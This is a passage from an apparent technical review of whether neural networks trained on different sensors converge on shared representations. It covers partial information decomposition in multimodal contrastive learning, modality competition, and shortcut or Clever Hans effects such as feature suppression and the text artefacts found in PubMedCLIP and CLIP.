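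*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global is misleading. The neighbour score measures which items are related, while CKA also depends on how strongly they are related. To get a global measure that ignores distances, the paper uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. With 1,024 items, each tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

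After calibration, this score also rose with model size. Its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You and colleagues conclude that networks agree about relations at both global and local scales.

They then required the distances to match too. They gave each shared link a weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where *D*<sub>A</sub> and *D*<sub>B</sub> are its lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. The table gives the average scores as a percentage of those without any distance requirement.

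| Strictness | Neighbour score | Tree score |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some fall in the score is inevitable because a stricter test can only lower it. These figures could come from an average mismatch of roughly 15–20%, which is not a huge disagreement. More importantly, scores also rose less with model size as the test became stricter. Larger networks agree more about which items are related, but there is much less evidence that they agree more about the distances between items.

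The tree is a less global measure than it sounds, because it always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of any tree, which may explain much of the 0.968 correlation. The study by You and colleagues also used the same 1,024 pictures, so Koepke and colleagues' objection applies to the tree too.

Two networks can have the same tree and still form different categories. In the example with the goose, both networks have a tree that links dog to cat, cat to goose, goose to car and car to truck. A common way to form two groups is to cut the longest link. In the camera network, that link is between the goose and the car, so the goose is grouped with the animals, but in the microphone network it is between the cat and the goose, so the goose is grouped with the vehicles.

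### Separate networks for separate motion sensors

Moreau, Vassilev and Chen (2021), in *When Neural Networks Using Different Sensors Create Similar Features*, compared networks that each received data from only one smartphone sensor: the accelerometer, the gyrometer (which measures rotation) or the magnetometer. The data came from about 16,000 one-minute recordings from a phone that one person carried while walking, running, cycling, standing still or travelling by car, bus, train or subway. The accelerometer and gyrometer record similar movements. The magnetometer mainly responds to nearby metal and electric motors, so Moreau and colleagues expected it to help most with recognising trains and subways.

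Each network summarised a recording in 128 numbers. For each pair of networks, the researchers found the combination of numbers in one that correlated most strongly with a combination in the other, then the next most strongly correlated combination, and so on. When the network classified the recordings from just the top eight combinations, performance fell by only a few percentage points. The features the networks shared were therefore largely the ones they used to tell the eight activities apart.

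Yet some networks did the task better than others. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of a network's answers that are right with the share of cases it finds, were about 90% for the accelerometer, 80% for the gyrometer and 67% for the magnetometer. Moreau and colleagues call this a paradox and do not resolve it.

One possible explanation is that the method finds the most correlated features even if their correlation is weak. Two networks can both have a feature for "subway" even if one network's feature is also often high for people walking past a metal fence, so a shared feature does not guarantee that the networks categorize recordings the same way.

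The labels also limit what this experiment can show. All three networks learned to output scores for the same eight activities, so their scores were bound to correlate if the networks did the task reasonably well. The researchers chose those activities, and networks trained on the same recordings without labels might not have shared these features.

The same problem affects a more recent result. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found for each word the direction inside a language model that most increases the chance of the model producing that word. They did the same for the classes in 19 image classifiers that were never trained on text. They used nearly 600 class names to fit a rotation between a language model's directions and a classifier's, and tested it on 120 others. Adding a rotated word direction to the classifier's internal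 activity raised the score of the matching class above almost all others. The method also worked in reverse. This is striking evidence that the networks share an arrangement of features they use, not just features they retain. But people chose the classifiers' 1,000 categories and labelled the training images with them.

### Telescopes and robots

Telescopes provide paired data from different sensors without captions. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) compared embeddings of the same galaxies from different telescopes and from spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) notes that earlier work on two sky surveys found more neighbour agreement in larger networks. It also reports that agreement grows faster with network size if researchers first fit a linear map from one survey's embeddings to the other's. These maps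 stretch some directions much more than others. Larger networks therefore seem to keep more of the same information from both surveys, but give it different weight in the distances between embeddings.

These comparisons are less independent than they seem. Most of the networks in *The Platonic Universe* (2025) had learned from ordinary photographs, so the researchers converted the telescope data into three-colour pictures. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026), 31 networks each embedded observations of the same 45,000 objects from two telescopes. Agreement in that design shows that one network represents two views of an object similarly, but not that networks trained on different sensors would form the same categories.

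*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) measures whether episodes that are neighbours in a network's embeddings of images and text are also neighbours in the motion of a robot's arm. Across three families of networks, networks with closer agreement between embeddings and motion tended to succeed at more tasks. The correlation weakened when the movement data came from a different kind of robot body, as one would expect from Bosch and colleagues' argument about animal bodies.

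### How much the inputs have in common

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, created artificial data with two inputs that shared some variables and each had others of its own. They passed the second input through a series of transformations that scrambled it without losing information. They then trained a separate network on each input to predict a label that depended on a fixed number of variables. By changing how many of the label's variables were shared, they could vary the unique information (what only one input carries) without changing the networks.

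The highest agreement between any two networks fell as unique information increased. Deeper networks could undo the scrambling and reach higher agreement when the inputs shared nearly all the relevant information, but extra depth made little difference when much of it was unique. The researchers used CKA without calibration, so the absolute scores are unreliable, but they tested the same network sizes at each level of unique information.

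They saw the same decline when they replaced pixels in Huh and colleagues' pictures with noise and deleted letters from the captions. This is weaker evidence, because damaging an input removes shared information without adding anything unique.

Agreement also did not reliably indicate performance when the inputs had little in common. In the artificial data, deeper networks consistently predicted the labels better, but with more than three unique variables, better prediction sometimes coincided with less agreement. A network can improve by learning something the other input does not contain.

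Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found a similar contrast in real video and sound. For each dataset, they trained networks of several depths and correlated their performance with their agreement across the two modalities:

| Task | Correlation for the video or image network | Correlation for the sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising written and spoken digits | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Detecting sarcasm | 0.40 | 0.18 |
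| Judging sentiment | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| Recognising emotions | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Detecting humour | −0.38 | −0.37 |

A picture of a digit and a recording of someone saying it share little except the digit's identity, which is also the label. A joke's delivery and the speaker's face may provide separate clues. These networks also learned from labels, so we can't tell from the results which categories they would have formed without labels.

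### What each view gains

The agreement on broad groups is the strongest support for the view that the world fixes the categories. It appears even between language models and image networks that never saw text, and it remains after calibration. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports similar convergence among networks for molecules, materials and proteins, which agree more as they perform better. But those networks learn from descriptions of matter that scientists have already prepared, not from raw sensor readings. Agreement between images and text also collapsed in the larger sets, which should not have happened if the world fixed finer categories too.

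Tjandrasuwita and colleagues' results favour the view that designers can calculate the categories, because the amount of shared information limited agreement as expected. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that two separately trained networks have the same embeddings up to a rotation if their modalities depict one world and the matching pairs used to train each network relate the same states of that world. This goes further than most identifiability results because a rotation preserves distances, but real sensors seldom meet the condition.

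The same work also shows how much the training data matter. A small text network scored 0.034 on Huh and colleagues' benchmark after training on captions from the photo site Flickr, and 0.125 after training on the text that accompanied 50 million web images. The higher score matched those of language models roughly a hundred or more times its size. But neither this result nor Tjandrasuwita and colleagues' experiments predicted which categories would form.

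The disagreement over details and distances supports the view that categories depend on sensors, design and chance, and the evidence is strongest for sensors. In the set of 15 million, image networks with different designs and training objectives agreed far more with one another than with language models. Design and chance may still matter, since even pairs of networks with the same kind of input disagreed on roughly four to six of every ten neighbours.

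A more decisive test would use no text or labels. For example, the car recordings that Bisulco and colleagues used include several sensors running at the same time. Researchers could train several networks on each sensor's data alone, each with different random starting weights. They could then compare which ten recordings each network places nearest to a given recording, and repeat this with larger and larger sets of recordings. Two networks trained on the same sensor would show how much agreement to expect when only the starting weights differ.

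In driving data, every sensor records nearly the same thing at two moments a second apart, so networks could share neighbours just because they place recordings from the same stretch of road together. The researchers would have to exclude neighbours from the same drive. They would also have to restrict how they shuffle the recordings when they calibrate the scores, as Gröger and colleagues advise for grouped data.

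If the laser-scanner and camera networks agreed almost as closely as two camera networks do, even in the largest sets, this would be strong evidence that the world determines fine categories as well as broad ones. If they agreed only on certain distinctions, it would matter whether the researchers had predicted which ones, for instance by using a pilot recording to estimate what the sensors share. Large differences between two camera networks would instead suggest that chance affects which categories a network learns.

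## What a network keeps and drops when it combines sensors

The networks in those comparisons each learned from one kind of input. Many machines instead feed data from all their sensors into a single network. Such a network can learn things it couldn't learn from any one sensor alone, but it can also come to rely on one sensor and learn little from the rest.

### Shared, unique and synergistic information

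*Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides what two sensors reveal into four amounts. Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?*, use it to analyse networks with several inputs. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be the two recordings and *Y* the target, meaning whatever someone later wants to find out from them. Then

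$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

The left side is the number of bits by which the two recordings together reduce uncertainty about the target. *Shared information*, *R*, is available from either recording alone. *Unique information*, *U*<sub>1</sub> or *U*<sub>2</sub>, is available from only one of them, and *synergistic information*, *S*, is available only from the two combined. The first recording alone therefore provides *R* + *U*<sub>1</sub> bits, and the second alone provides *R* + *U*<sub>2</sub>.

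A light controlled by a switch at each end of a staircase is an example of synergy. The light is on exactly when the switches are in different positions. Suppose each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, and each has its own sensor. Someone who knows the position of only one switch can only guess whether the light is on, but someone who knows both can be certain. At the opposite extreme, both sensors measure the position of the same switch, and that position is the target.

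| Set-up | First sensor alone | Second sensor alone | Both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same switch; target is its position | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | *R* = 1 |
| Different switches; target is the light | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | *S* = 1 |

None of the four amounts can be negative, so the three measurements determine all of them here. In less extreme cases, the measurements leave one amount undetermined, and researchers have proposed several definitions for fixing its value.

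The result also depends on the target. If the target is the position of the upstairs switch instead of the state of the light, the same two sensors provide one bit of unique information and no synergy. Training without labels has no target, so designers who don't know how people will use an embedding would ideally keep all the information that might matter.

### Why matching sensors keeps mainly what they share

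Suppose one encoder turns *X*<sub>1</sub> into an embedding *Z*<sub>1</sub>, another turns *X*<sub>2</sub> into *Z*<sub>2</sub>, and contrastive training matches them in batches of *N* pairs. With information measured in natural logarithms, the InfoNCE loss obeys

$$\log N - \mathcal{L} \;\le\; I(Z_1;Z_2) \;\le\; I(X_1;X_2)$$

The left inequality means that a low loss requires embeddings that contain information about each other. The right inequality holds because each encoder receives only one sensor's data, so it cannot add information about the other. Once the embeddings contain everything the recordings have in common, further detail cannot lower the loss.

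When both sensors record the same switch, the contrastive matching loss can fall from log *N*, which is what guessing achieves, to log *N* − log 2. When they record different switches, the loss cannot fall below log *N*, because every combination of positions occurs exactly as often as it would by chance. The network then has nothing to learn from contrastive matching, even though the two sensors together determine whether the light is on.

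Adding a third sensor that detects the light would not help if training still matched the sensors in pairs, because any two of the three recordings are independent. Matching the light against both switches together would work. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a term for dependence among several inputs at once. The method solves artificial tasks on which matching in pairs fails.

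Matching in pairs is a sensible choice if the sensors mostly repeat each other. This is the *multiview redundancy assumption*. For some small ε, it requires

$$I(X_1;Y\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad I(X_2;Y\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon$$

Under this assumption, someone who has one recording learns almost nothing more about the target from the other. The left-hand quantities equal *U*<sub>1</sub> + *S* and *U*<sub>2</sub> + *S*, so unique and synergistic information must both be small. The assumption is reasonable for photographs and captions if the target is the object the caption names. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Factorized Contrastive Learning* that it often fails for medical sensors and for robots with force sensors.

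Liang and colleagues also calculate the cost when it fails. If the embeddings contain all the shared information and nothing else about the target, they provide

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y\mid X_2) - I(X_2;Y\mid X_1)$$

For a target that depends on one shared bit and one unique bit from each sensor, the formula gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For the staircase light, it gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is impossible. The formula equals *R* − *S*, so it correctly describes the loss of unique information only when there is no synergy.

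The calculation assumes that the encoders drop unique information, but the loss does not force them to. Wen and colleagues note that contrastive training is not guaranteed to remove details that only one sensor records. In Daunhawer and colleagues' tests of identifiability on artificial data, nothing specific to one modality remained in the embeddings. But in Liang and colleagues' tests, where each input combined a shared set of 50 hidden numbers with 50 of its own, the embeddings held about 12 bits about the shared numbers and 4 bits about the unique ones after standard contrastive training. A designer can predict that this objective does nothing to preserve unique information, but not how much will remain.

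### Objectives that keep more

Liang and colleagues' own method, FactorCL, trains separate embeddings for shared and unique information. It starts from an identity for what the first sensor adds to the second:

$$I(X_1;Y\mid X_2) = I(X_1;Y) - I(X_1;X_2) + I(X_1;X_2\mid Y)$$

The method estimates each term with a contrastive loss. Since *Y* is unknown, it uses altered copies of the recordings instead and treats whatever the alterations preserve as relevant. One of Liang and colleagues' examples pairs a picture of a car on a highway with a caption comparing the car to a cheetah. The highway is a clue that the car is moving fast, so an alteration that crops it out would train the network to ignore it.

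On the artificial data, FactorCL's unique embeddings held 7 to 8 bits about the unique numbers, nearly twice as much as standard training kept. But they also held more than 9 bits about the shared numbers, almost as much as the shared embeddings did, so the method did not separate the two kinds of information cleanly. FactorCL also measures shared information as *R* − *S*, so it does not model synergy.

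Dufumier and colleagues' method, CoMM, combines the sensors before matching anything. It makes two altered copies of the whole recording, passes each through the encoders and a transformer that fuses their outputs, and matches the resulting embeddings *Z*′ and *Z*″. It also matches each of them with *Z*<sub>i</sub>, the embedding that the network produces from sensor *i* alone. With Î for the contrastive estimate of mutual information, the loss is

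$$\mathcal{L} = -\hat I(Z';Z'') - \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big[\hat I(Z_i;Z')+\hat I(Z_i;Z'')\Big]$$

The first term can favour synergistic information, because both fused embeddings draw on both sensors. The other terms help the network learn what each sensor provides alone. Dufumier and colleagues prove that a flexible enough network will keep all the information relevant to the target if the alterations preserve all of that information and nothing else. No single set of alterations can meet this condition for every target, because different targets require different amounts of information.

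Even a network that keeps all the information from its sensors may not make the synergistic part easy to read. Let *a* and *b* be the positions of the two switches, with +1 for up and −1 for down. An embedding that contains only *a* and *b* identifies every possible recording, so it can satisfy CoMM's first term. It also determines whether the light is on, but a linear probe cannot extract this, because no weighted sum of *a* and *b* separates equal positions from different ones. Adding the product *ab* to the embedding would make this easy, because *ab* is −1 exactly when the light is on.

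Yarici and AlRegib (2026), in *SynCo*, add a term that encourages the network to compute such combinations. A linear model *P* predicts the fused embedding from the single-sensor embeddings, and SynCo subtracts the prediction:

$$Z_{\text{res}} = Z - P(Z_1,Z_2)$$

If the fused embedding contained *a*, *b* and *ab*, the model could predict *a* and *b*, leaving only *ab* as the remainder. SynCo then applies a contrastive loss to these remainders from the two altered copies. *InfMasking* (Wen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method with the same aim. It hides most of each sensor's features before fusion and matches the result with the embedding of the complete input.

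Researchers compare these methods on artificial pictures that each have one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Pairs of pictures stand in for two sensors. In one test the two pictures always have the same shape, so shape is shared and texture is unique. In another, each texture in the first picture always comes with a particular colour in the second during training. A linear probe then has to tell whether new pairs follow this rule, which requires both pictures. Yarici and AlRegib report these accuracies:

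| Method | Shared (chance 10%) | Unique (chance 10%) | Synergistic (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contrastive | 100.0% | 11.6% | 50.0% |
| Standard plus a term for each picture alone | 99.7% | 86.9% | 50.0% |
| FactorCL | 99.8% | 62.5% | 46.5% |
| CoMM | 99.9% | 86.6% | 71.6% |
| InfMasking | 99.9% | 89.1% | 76.1% |
| SynCo | 99.9% | 90.2% | 77.6% |

The results for shared and unique information match the theory well. The synergy test is harder to interpret. During training, the texture of one picture determines the colour of the other, so the pictures, unlike the two switches, are not independent. Also, a score of 50% shows only that a linear probe failed. When Yarici and AlRegib replaced SynCo's linear model with a transformer, it scored 71.5% on the synergy test using the single-picture embeddings. Those embeddings contained the necessary textures and colours, but not in a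 form that a linear probe could use.

Reconstruction gives a similar pattern. In Wen and colleagues' InfMasking experiments, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of the pictures scored 82.4% on unique information and 50.1% on synergy. *UrbanFusion* (Mühlematter, Che and colleagues, 2026) combines reconstruction with matching for street photographs, satellite images and maps. Its network matches the embedding of a random group of inputs with that of the remaining inputs, and rebuilds every input's features from each group, so details that appear in only one input still matter.

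The training method made a large difference on a robotics dataset with real sensors. Dufumier and colleagues trained networks without labels on camera images and on readings of the robot's own position and movement. They then used a linear model to predict the position of the end of the robot's arm. The mean squared error (in units of 10<sup>−4</sup>) was 33.1 with standard contrastive training, 7.6 after adding a term for each sensor alone, and 4.6 with CoMM. Most of the improvement came from the single-sensor terms, which suggests that standard training had mainly lost unique information. On hospital records, however, the three methods scored within about one percentage point of one another.

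### When one sensor crowds out another

A network may not learn from every sensor, even when its training objective favours information from all of them. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) examines why a network trained on several inputs sometimes performs worse than one trained on the best input alone, and proves that this happens in a simplified setting.

In this setting, every class has its own pattern in each modality, such as a bark in the sound and a dog's outline in the picture. Occasionally the pattern in one modality is too weak to identify the class. Each modality has a one-layer encoder with a small group of units for each class. To score a class, the network adds the outputs of that class's groups in both encoders. It learns from examples labeled with the correct class.

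The starting weights are random, so a few units happen to respond slightly to the right pattern. Let Γ be the strongest such response for one class in one encoder. In the first phase of training, it grows roughly as

$$\Gamma_{t+1} \approx \Gamma_t + \eta A\,\Gamma_t^{\,q-1}, \qquad q\ge 3$$

where η is the step size and *A* stays roughly constant. With *q* = 3, growth is proportional to the square of the response, so a small lead widens quickly. Suppose the two patterns are equally strong, and the response to the bark starts at 0.011 while the response to the outline starts at 0.010. By the time the bark's response reaches 1, the outline's has reached only about 0.1, so a lead of 10% has become a tenfold difference.

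In the second phase, the units that detect the bark reduce the loss. The network soon classifies the training examples correctly, which removes the errors that could have made the units that detect the outline grow. Those units stay close to their random starting level until training has almost finished.

For each class, the modality that the network learns is the one with the larger value of

$$\Gamma_0 \cdot d^{\,1/(q-2)}$$

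where *d* measures the strength of that class's pattern in the training data. A designer could estimate *d* in advance, but Γ<sub>0</sub> depends on the random weights. If both patterns are equally strong, each modality has about an even chance. Even when one is far stronger, the proof leaves the weaker one a small chance that does not vanish.

Because this happens separately for each class, one network could learn to recognise dogs from sound and trucks from pictures, while another that started from different weights did the reverse. Both would classify the training data perfectly. But if the microphone failed, the first would stop recognising dogs and the second would stop recognising trucks.

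Huang and colleagues show that the combined network's error is roughly a weighted average of the errors from each modality alone. If sound alone fails on 2% of cases, pictures alone fail on 4%, and each dominates for half the classes, the combined network fails on about 3%, which is worse than using sound alone. In an experiment with images and text, the jointly trained image encoder had zero accuracy on some classes, such as "fabric", that a network trained on images alone could partly recognise.

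The proof makes assumptions that real systems may not meet. It requires labels, one-layer encoders, fusion by simple addition, a separate pattern for each class in each modality, and units that respond very weakly to small inputs. If the units responded in proportion to their input, a 10% lead would stay at 10%.

Something similar can happen without labels, as it apparently did in LeAVJEPA when every view contained both sound and video. CoMM's single-sensor terms may help to prevent this. When Wen and colleagues removed them, accuracy on the synergy test fell from 71.4% to 58.7%, with a standard deviation of 7 points between runs. Dufumier and colleagues give a different reason why the terms matter. They say the network has to learn each sensor's features before it can learn how they combine, and the terms speed up that first stage.

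### Evidence from recent and larger models

Competition still occurs with real sensors. *SiMO* (2026) reports that an object detector trained jointly on several sensors did worse than one that used only a laser scanner. The paper's explanation is that useful information is easier to extract from the laser data, so the part of the network that processes those data learns faster. If so, a designer could have predicted which sensor would dominate by training a network on each one separately and comparing how fast the networks learned.

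The evidence from large models is more encouraging, but it mostly concerns images and text. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on about a trillion tokens, the small units into which software divides text and images. A model trained on text and video predicted ordinary web text slightly better, and less familiar text slightly worse, than one trained on the same text alone. Captioned images did more harm, which Tong and colleagues attribute to the wording of the captions. Giving text and images separate feed-forward layers, which process each token individually, improved performance on both, which suggests that competition between them depends partly on the architecture.

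*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from researchers at Meta and Oxford, found that modalities can both help and compete with each other, and confirmed its main results on models with 13.5 billion weights. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data improved performance on images, while adding image-understanding data slightly reduced performance on text. Very simple tasks in one modality tended to help the other, but more complex tasks competed with it. When the researchers introduced images late in training, the model relied too heavily on what it had already learned from text, which they call "vision laziness". This resembles the second phase of Huang and colleagues' proof, except that text got its lead from the training schedule instead of random weights.

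These experiments provide little evidence about the role of chance. Every run in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* used the same random seed. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports results from three seeds for an image-and-text model with 7 billion weights. The standard deviations of its benchmark scores were only 0.001 to 0.011, but all three runs received the data in the same order. *Do Pretrained Backbones Transfer to Physical Sensors?* (2026) used different seeds to repeat the final stage of training for object detectors that used cameras, depth data and laser scanners. Scores mostly varied by less than one percentage point between seeds, and by up to 1.75 points in dense fog. The seeds did not affect the earlier training, in which the networks had learned most of their features.

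Stable scores would not rule out the kind of randomness that Huang and colleagues describe. With a thousand equally difficult classes and two equally informative sensors, a network would learn about 500 classes from each sensor in every run. Its overall accuracy would hardly change, even if it learned a different set of classes from each sensor every time. To detect this, researchers would have to switch off one sensor and compare the accuracy on each class across runs with different random seeds.

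### What designers can predict

Designers can predict some effects of a design directly from the theory. When Dufumier and colleagues replaced CoMM's transformer with a linear layer, accuracy on the synergy test fell to 50.0%, as expected if detecting the rule requires a nonlinear combination. The theory also implies that a network will learn very little from matching two nearly independent sensors.

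Other effects are harder to anticipate. CoMM normally crops both pictures at random when it makes altered copies. When Dufumier and colleagues stopped cropping the first picture, the network's accuracy for that picture's texture fell from 84% to 26%, and its accuracy for synergy fell to chance. The network could probably match the uncropped copies by some easier feature, and so learned less about the texture. A designer who knew the sensors and the general form of the loss but overlooked the cropping would have predicted the wrong result.

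Designers are least able to predict which sensor the network will rely on for each category. They can reduce the role of chance by training the encoders separately before combining them. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) analyses this approach in a simplified model, where the original imbalance between sensors can grow, persist, reverse or disappear depending on how long each encoder trains first. The timing has to be accurate, because too much early training for the weaker sensor can make it dominant.

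## Unintended features: recording artefacts and other shortcuts

A network with several sensors can also learn features that nobody meant to record. Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017), in *Objects that Sound*, trained a network on about 263,000 ten-second YouTube clips of musical instruments, singing and tools. It received one video frame and one second of sound, and had to decide whether they came from the same moment of the same video. They wanted the network to learn what a violin looks and sounds like, and argued that recognising such things was "the only way for a network to solve the task".

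Their own software created another way to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. To make a matching pair, it picked a random frame and cut out one second of sound centred on that frame. The videos ran at 25 frames a second, so the middle of the sound always fell on a multiple of 0.04 seconds. To make a non-matching pair, the software took the sound from a random point in a different video. At 48,000 sound samples a second, the middle of that sound fell on a multiple of 0.04 seconds only about once in 1,920 times. A network that could detect this timing could therefore reject almost every non-matching pair without using the picture, by placing sounds with any other timing far from all the pictures.

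The network apparently detected the timing, at least sometimes. Arandjelović and Zisserman suspect that video compression or resampling left faint traces in the sound. They removed the shortcut by taking the sound for non-matching pairs from multiples of 0.04 seconds, as in the matching pairs. Accuracy on the training task fell from 87.6% to 81.9%, but the embeddings got better. The network with the shortcut had been consistently 1–2% worse at retrieving related images and sounds. An earlier network, L³-Net, did not have this problem because its training randomly shifted the sound by up to a second in both matching and non-matching pairs.

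Watching the clips beforehand would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in the rule for pairing them. A designer who compared the rules for matching and non-matching pairs could have noticed the difference in timing, but would also have had to guess that a network could detect it. A different objective, InfoNCE, would have prevented this shortcut, because it takes its non-matching sounds from the other matching pairs in the batch, which all have the same timing.

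### How easy features suppress harder ones

Chen, Luo and Li (2020) showed in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* that one easy feature can act as a shortcut and stop a contrastive network from learning others. They call this *feature suppression*. They used SimCLR, a method that makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to match them.

In one experiment, each image contained two handwritten digits on a canvas 112 pixels across. One digit was always 20 pixels across, and the researchers made the other larger in steps. After training without labels, they measured how well a linear probe could identify digits of each size:

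| Size of the second digit | Accuracy on the 20-pixel digit | Accuracy on the second digit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 40 pixels | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 99.0% |
| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 99.4% |

An untrained network scored 16.5% on the small digit, so the trained one had learned almost nothing about it. The small digit was still legible, and a network trained with labels identified it at least 99% of the time at every step. Changing the temperature τ in the loss helped only a little. The best result with the largest second digit was 39.9%.

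In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added a random number to each image as extra channels, which the random alterations did not change. On a set of small colour photographs, a number shorter than 15 bits made the network ignore the photographs completely. Larger batches and other contrastive losses did not prevent this.

The InfoNCE formula shows why so few bits are enough. In a batch of 1,024 pairs, guessing gives a loss of log 1,024, or about 6.93. A network that matches images only by a 10-bit number confuses only images that share a number, so its loss can fall to about 0.57. With 15 bits it can fall to about 0.02, and learning about the photographs can hardly reduce it further. Each extra bit doubles the batch size needed to keep the loss at the same level. Chen and colleagues point out that 30 bits would require batches of more than a billion images.

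Spectral theory, which ranks features by how strongly the paired inputs share them, gives the same answer. Any score that depends only on the random number is identical for both copies, so its singular value is 1, the highest possible. A 10-bit number allows 1,023 independent scores of this kind, but the networks' final outputs had only 64 or 128 numbers. A designer who knew about the extra channels could have calculated that they would crowd out the photographs. With the digits, a designer might have guessed that the networks would favour the larger one, but probably not that the smaller one would be almost lost once the larger reached 60 pixels.

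The effect also depends on the type of training objective. The random number did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, which still has to learn to reconstruct the photograph.

These datasets are artificial, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but ordinary photographs have a similar problem. Two crops of one photograph usually share colours, so a network can match them by colour and learn less about the objects. Designers prevent this by randomly changing the colours of each crop, but this approach works only for features they already know to disrupt. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) explains why minimising InfoNCE does not in general prevent suppression, and shows that different training pairs lead to different features. CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, sometimes gives very similar embeddings to images with different content, a fault that *Learning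 the Unlearned* (2024) links to suppression.

### Clever Hans effects in unsupervised models

In the early twentieth century, a horse named Hans became famous in Germany for seeming to do arithmetic. *The Clever Hans Mirage* recounts that he was responding to his trainer's involuntary body language. Researchers now use the term "Clever Hans effect" when a model gives right answers for the wrong reasons.

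Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such effects in networks trained without class labels. They took pairs of images that a network had given similar embeddings and used a form of relevance propagation, an attribution method, to find which parts of the two images made the embeddings similar. The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

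They began with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical scans and their captions. It gave similar embeddings to chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19, but mainly because of text printed on the scans. A classifier built on these embeddings detected COVID-19 with 88.6% accuracy. On the test scans from a mixed collection hosted on GitHub, its accuracy was only 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the scans without COVID-19, or about ten of only 25. It made no mistakes on the other scans without COVID-19, which came from a single American source.

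Kauffmann and colleagues then tested three general image networks: CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which matches altered copies of an image without using non-matching examples. CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. All three matched pictures of fish by the people holding them. The researchers trained a classifier on each network's embeddings and tested it on truck pictures with the logo added to every one, and on fish pictures with and without people:

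| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

In the truck test, the logo hurt only CLIP, and 55% of CLIP's mistakes on these pictures were calling another vehicle a garbage truck. Removing the ten internal feature maps that responded most to text returned its accuracy with the logo to 85.0%. The results for fish are less clear. Barlow Twins did much worse on pictures with people than on pictures without them, but SimCLR did equally badly on both, so people may not explain its drop. The types of mistake are better evidence. On pictures with people, more than 70% of the mistakes by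 SimCLR and Barlow Twins were choosing one of the six fish most often photographed with people, compared with 55% for the network trained with labels.

The study also covered systems that detect faults in factory products by comparing photographs of them with photographs of good ones. One simple detector relied partly on very fine detail unrelated to faults. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths such detail away, the share of faulty products the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the photographs before they reached the detector largely solved the problem.

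Inspecting the data would have revealed some of this. In the COVID-19 training set, every positive scan but only 6% of the negative ones came from GitHub, so counting scans by source would have shown that the source largely predicted the label. But PubMedCLIP had already learned from other images to emphasise printed text, and no count of these scans could have shown that. Counting logos would have flagged garbage trucks as a risk for all the networks, but only CLIP was affected.

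Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come less from the data than from the learning method. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and text or a face in the picture often helps. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match random crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in both crops. These explanations are plausible, and a designer could have thought of them beforehand. But CLIP was also trained on different images, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

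### Brain recordings, tissue slides and satellite passes

Sensor data without captions can contain shortcuts too. In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) studied three networks that had learned by filling in hidden parts of thousands of hours of electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The researchers tested the networks on four small datasets on mental arithmetic, sleep deprivation, dementia and stress. In all 12 combinations of network and dataset, differences between people explained 13 to 89 times as much of the variation in the embeddings as they would have by chance.

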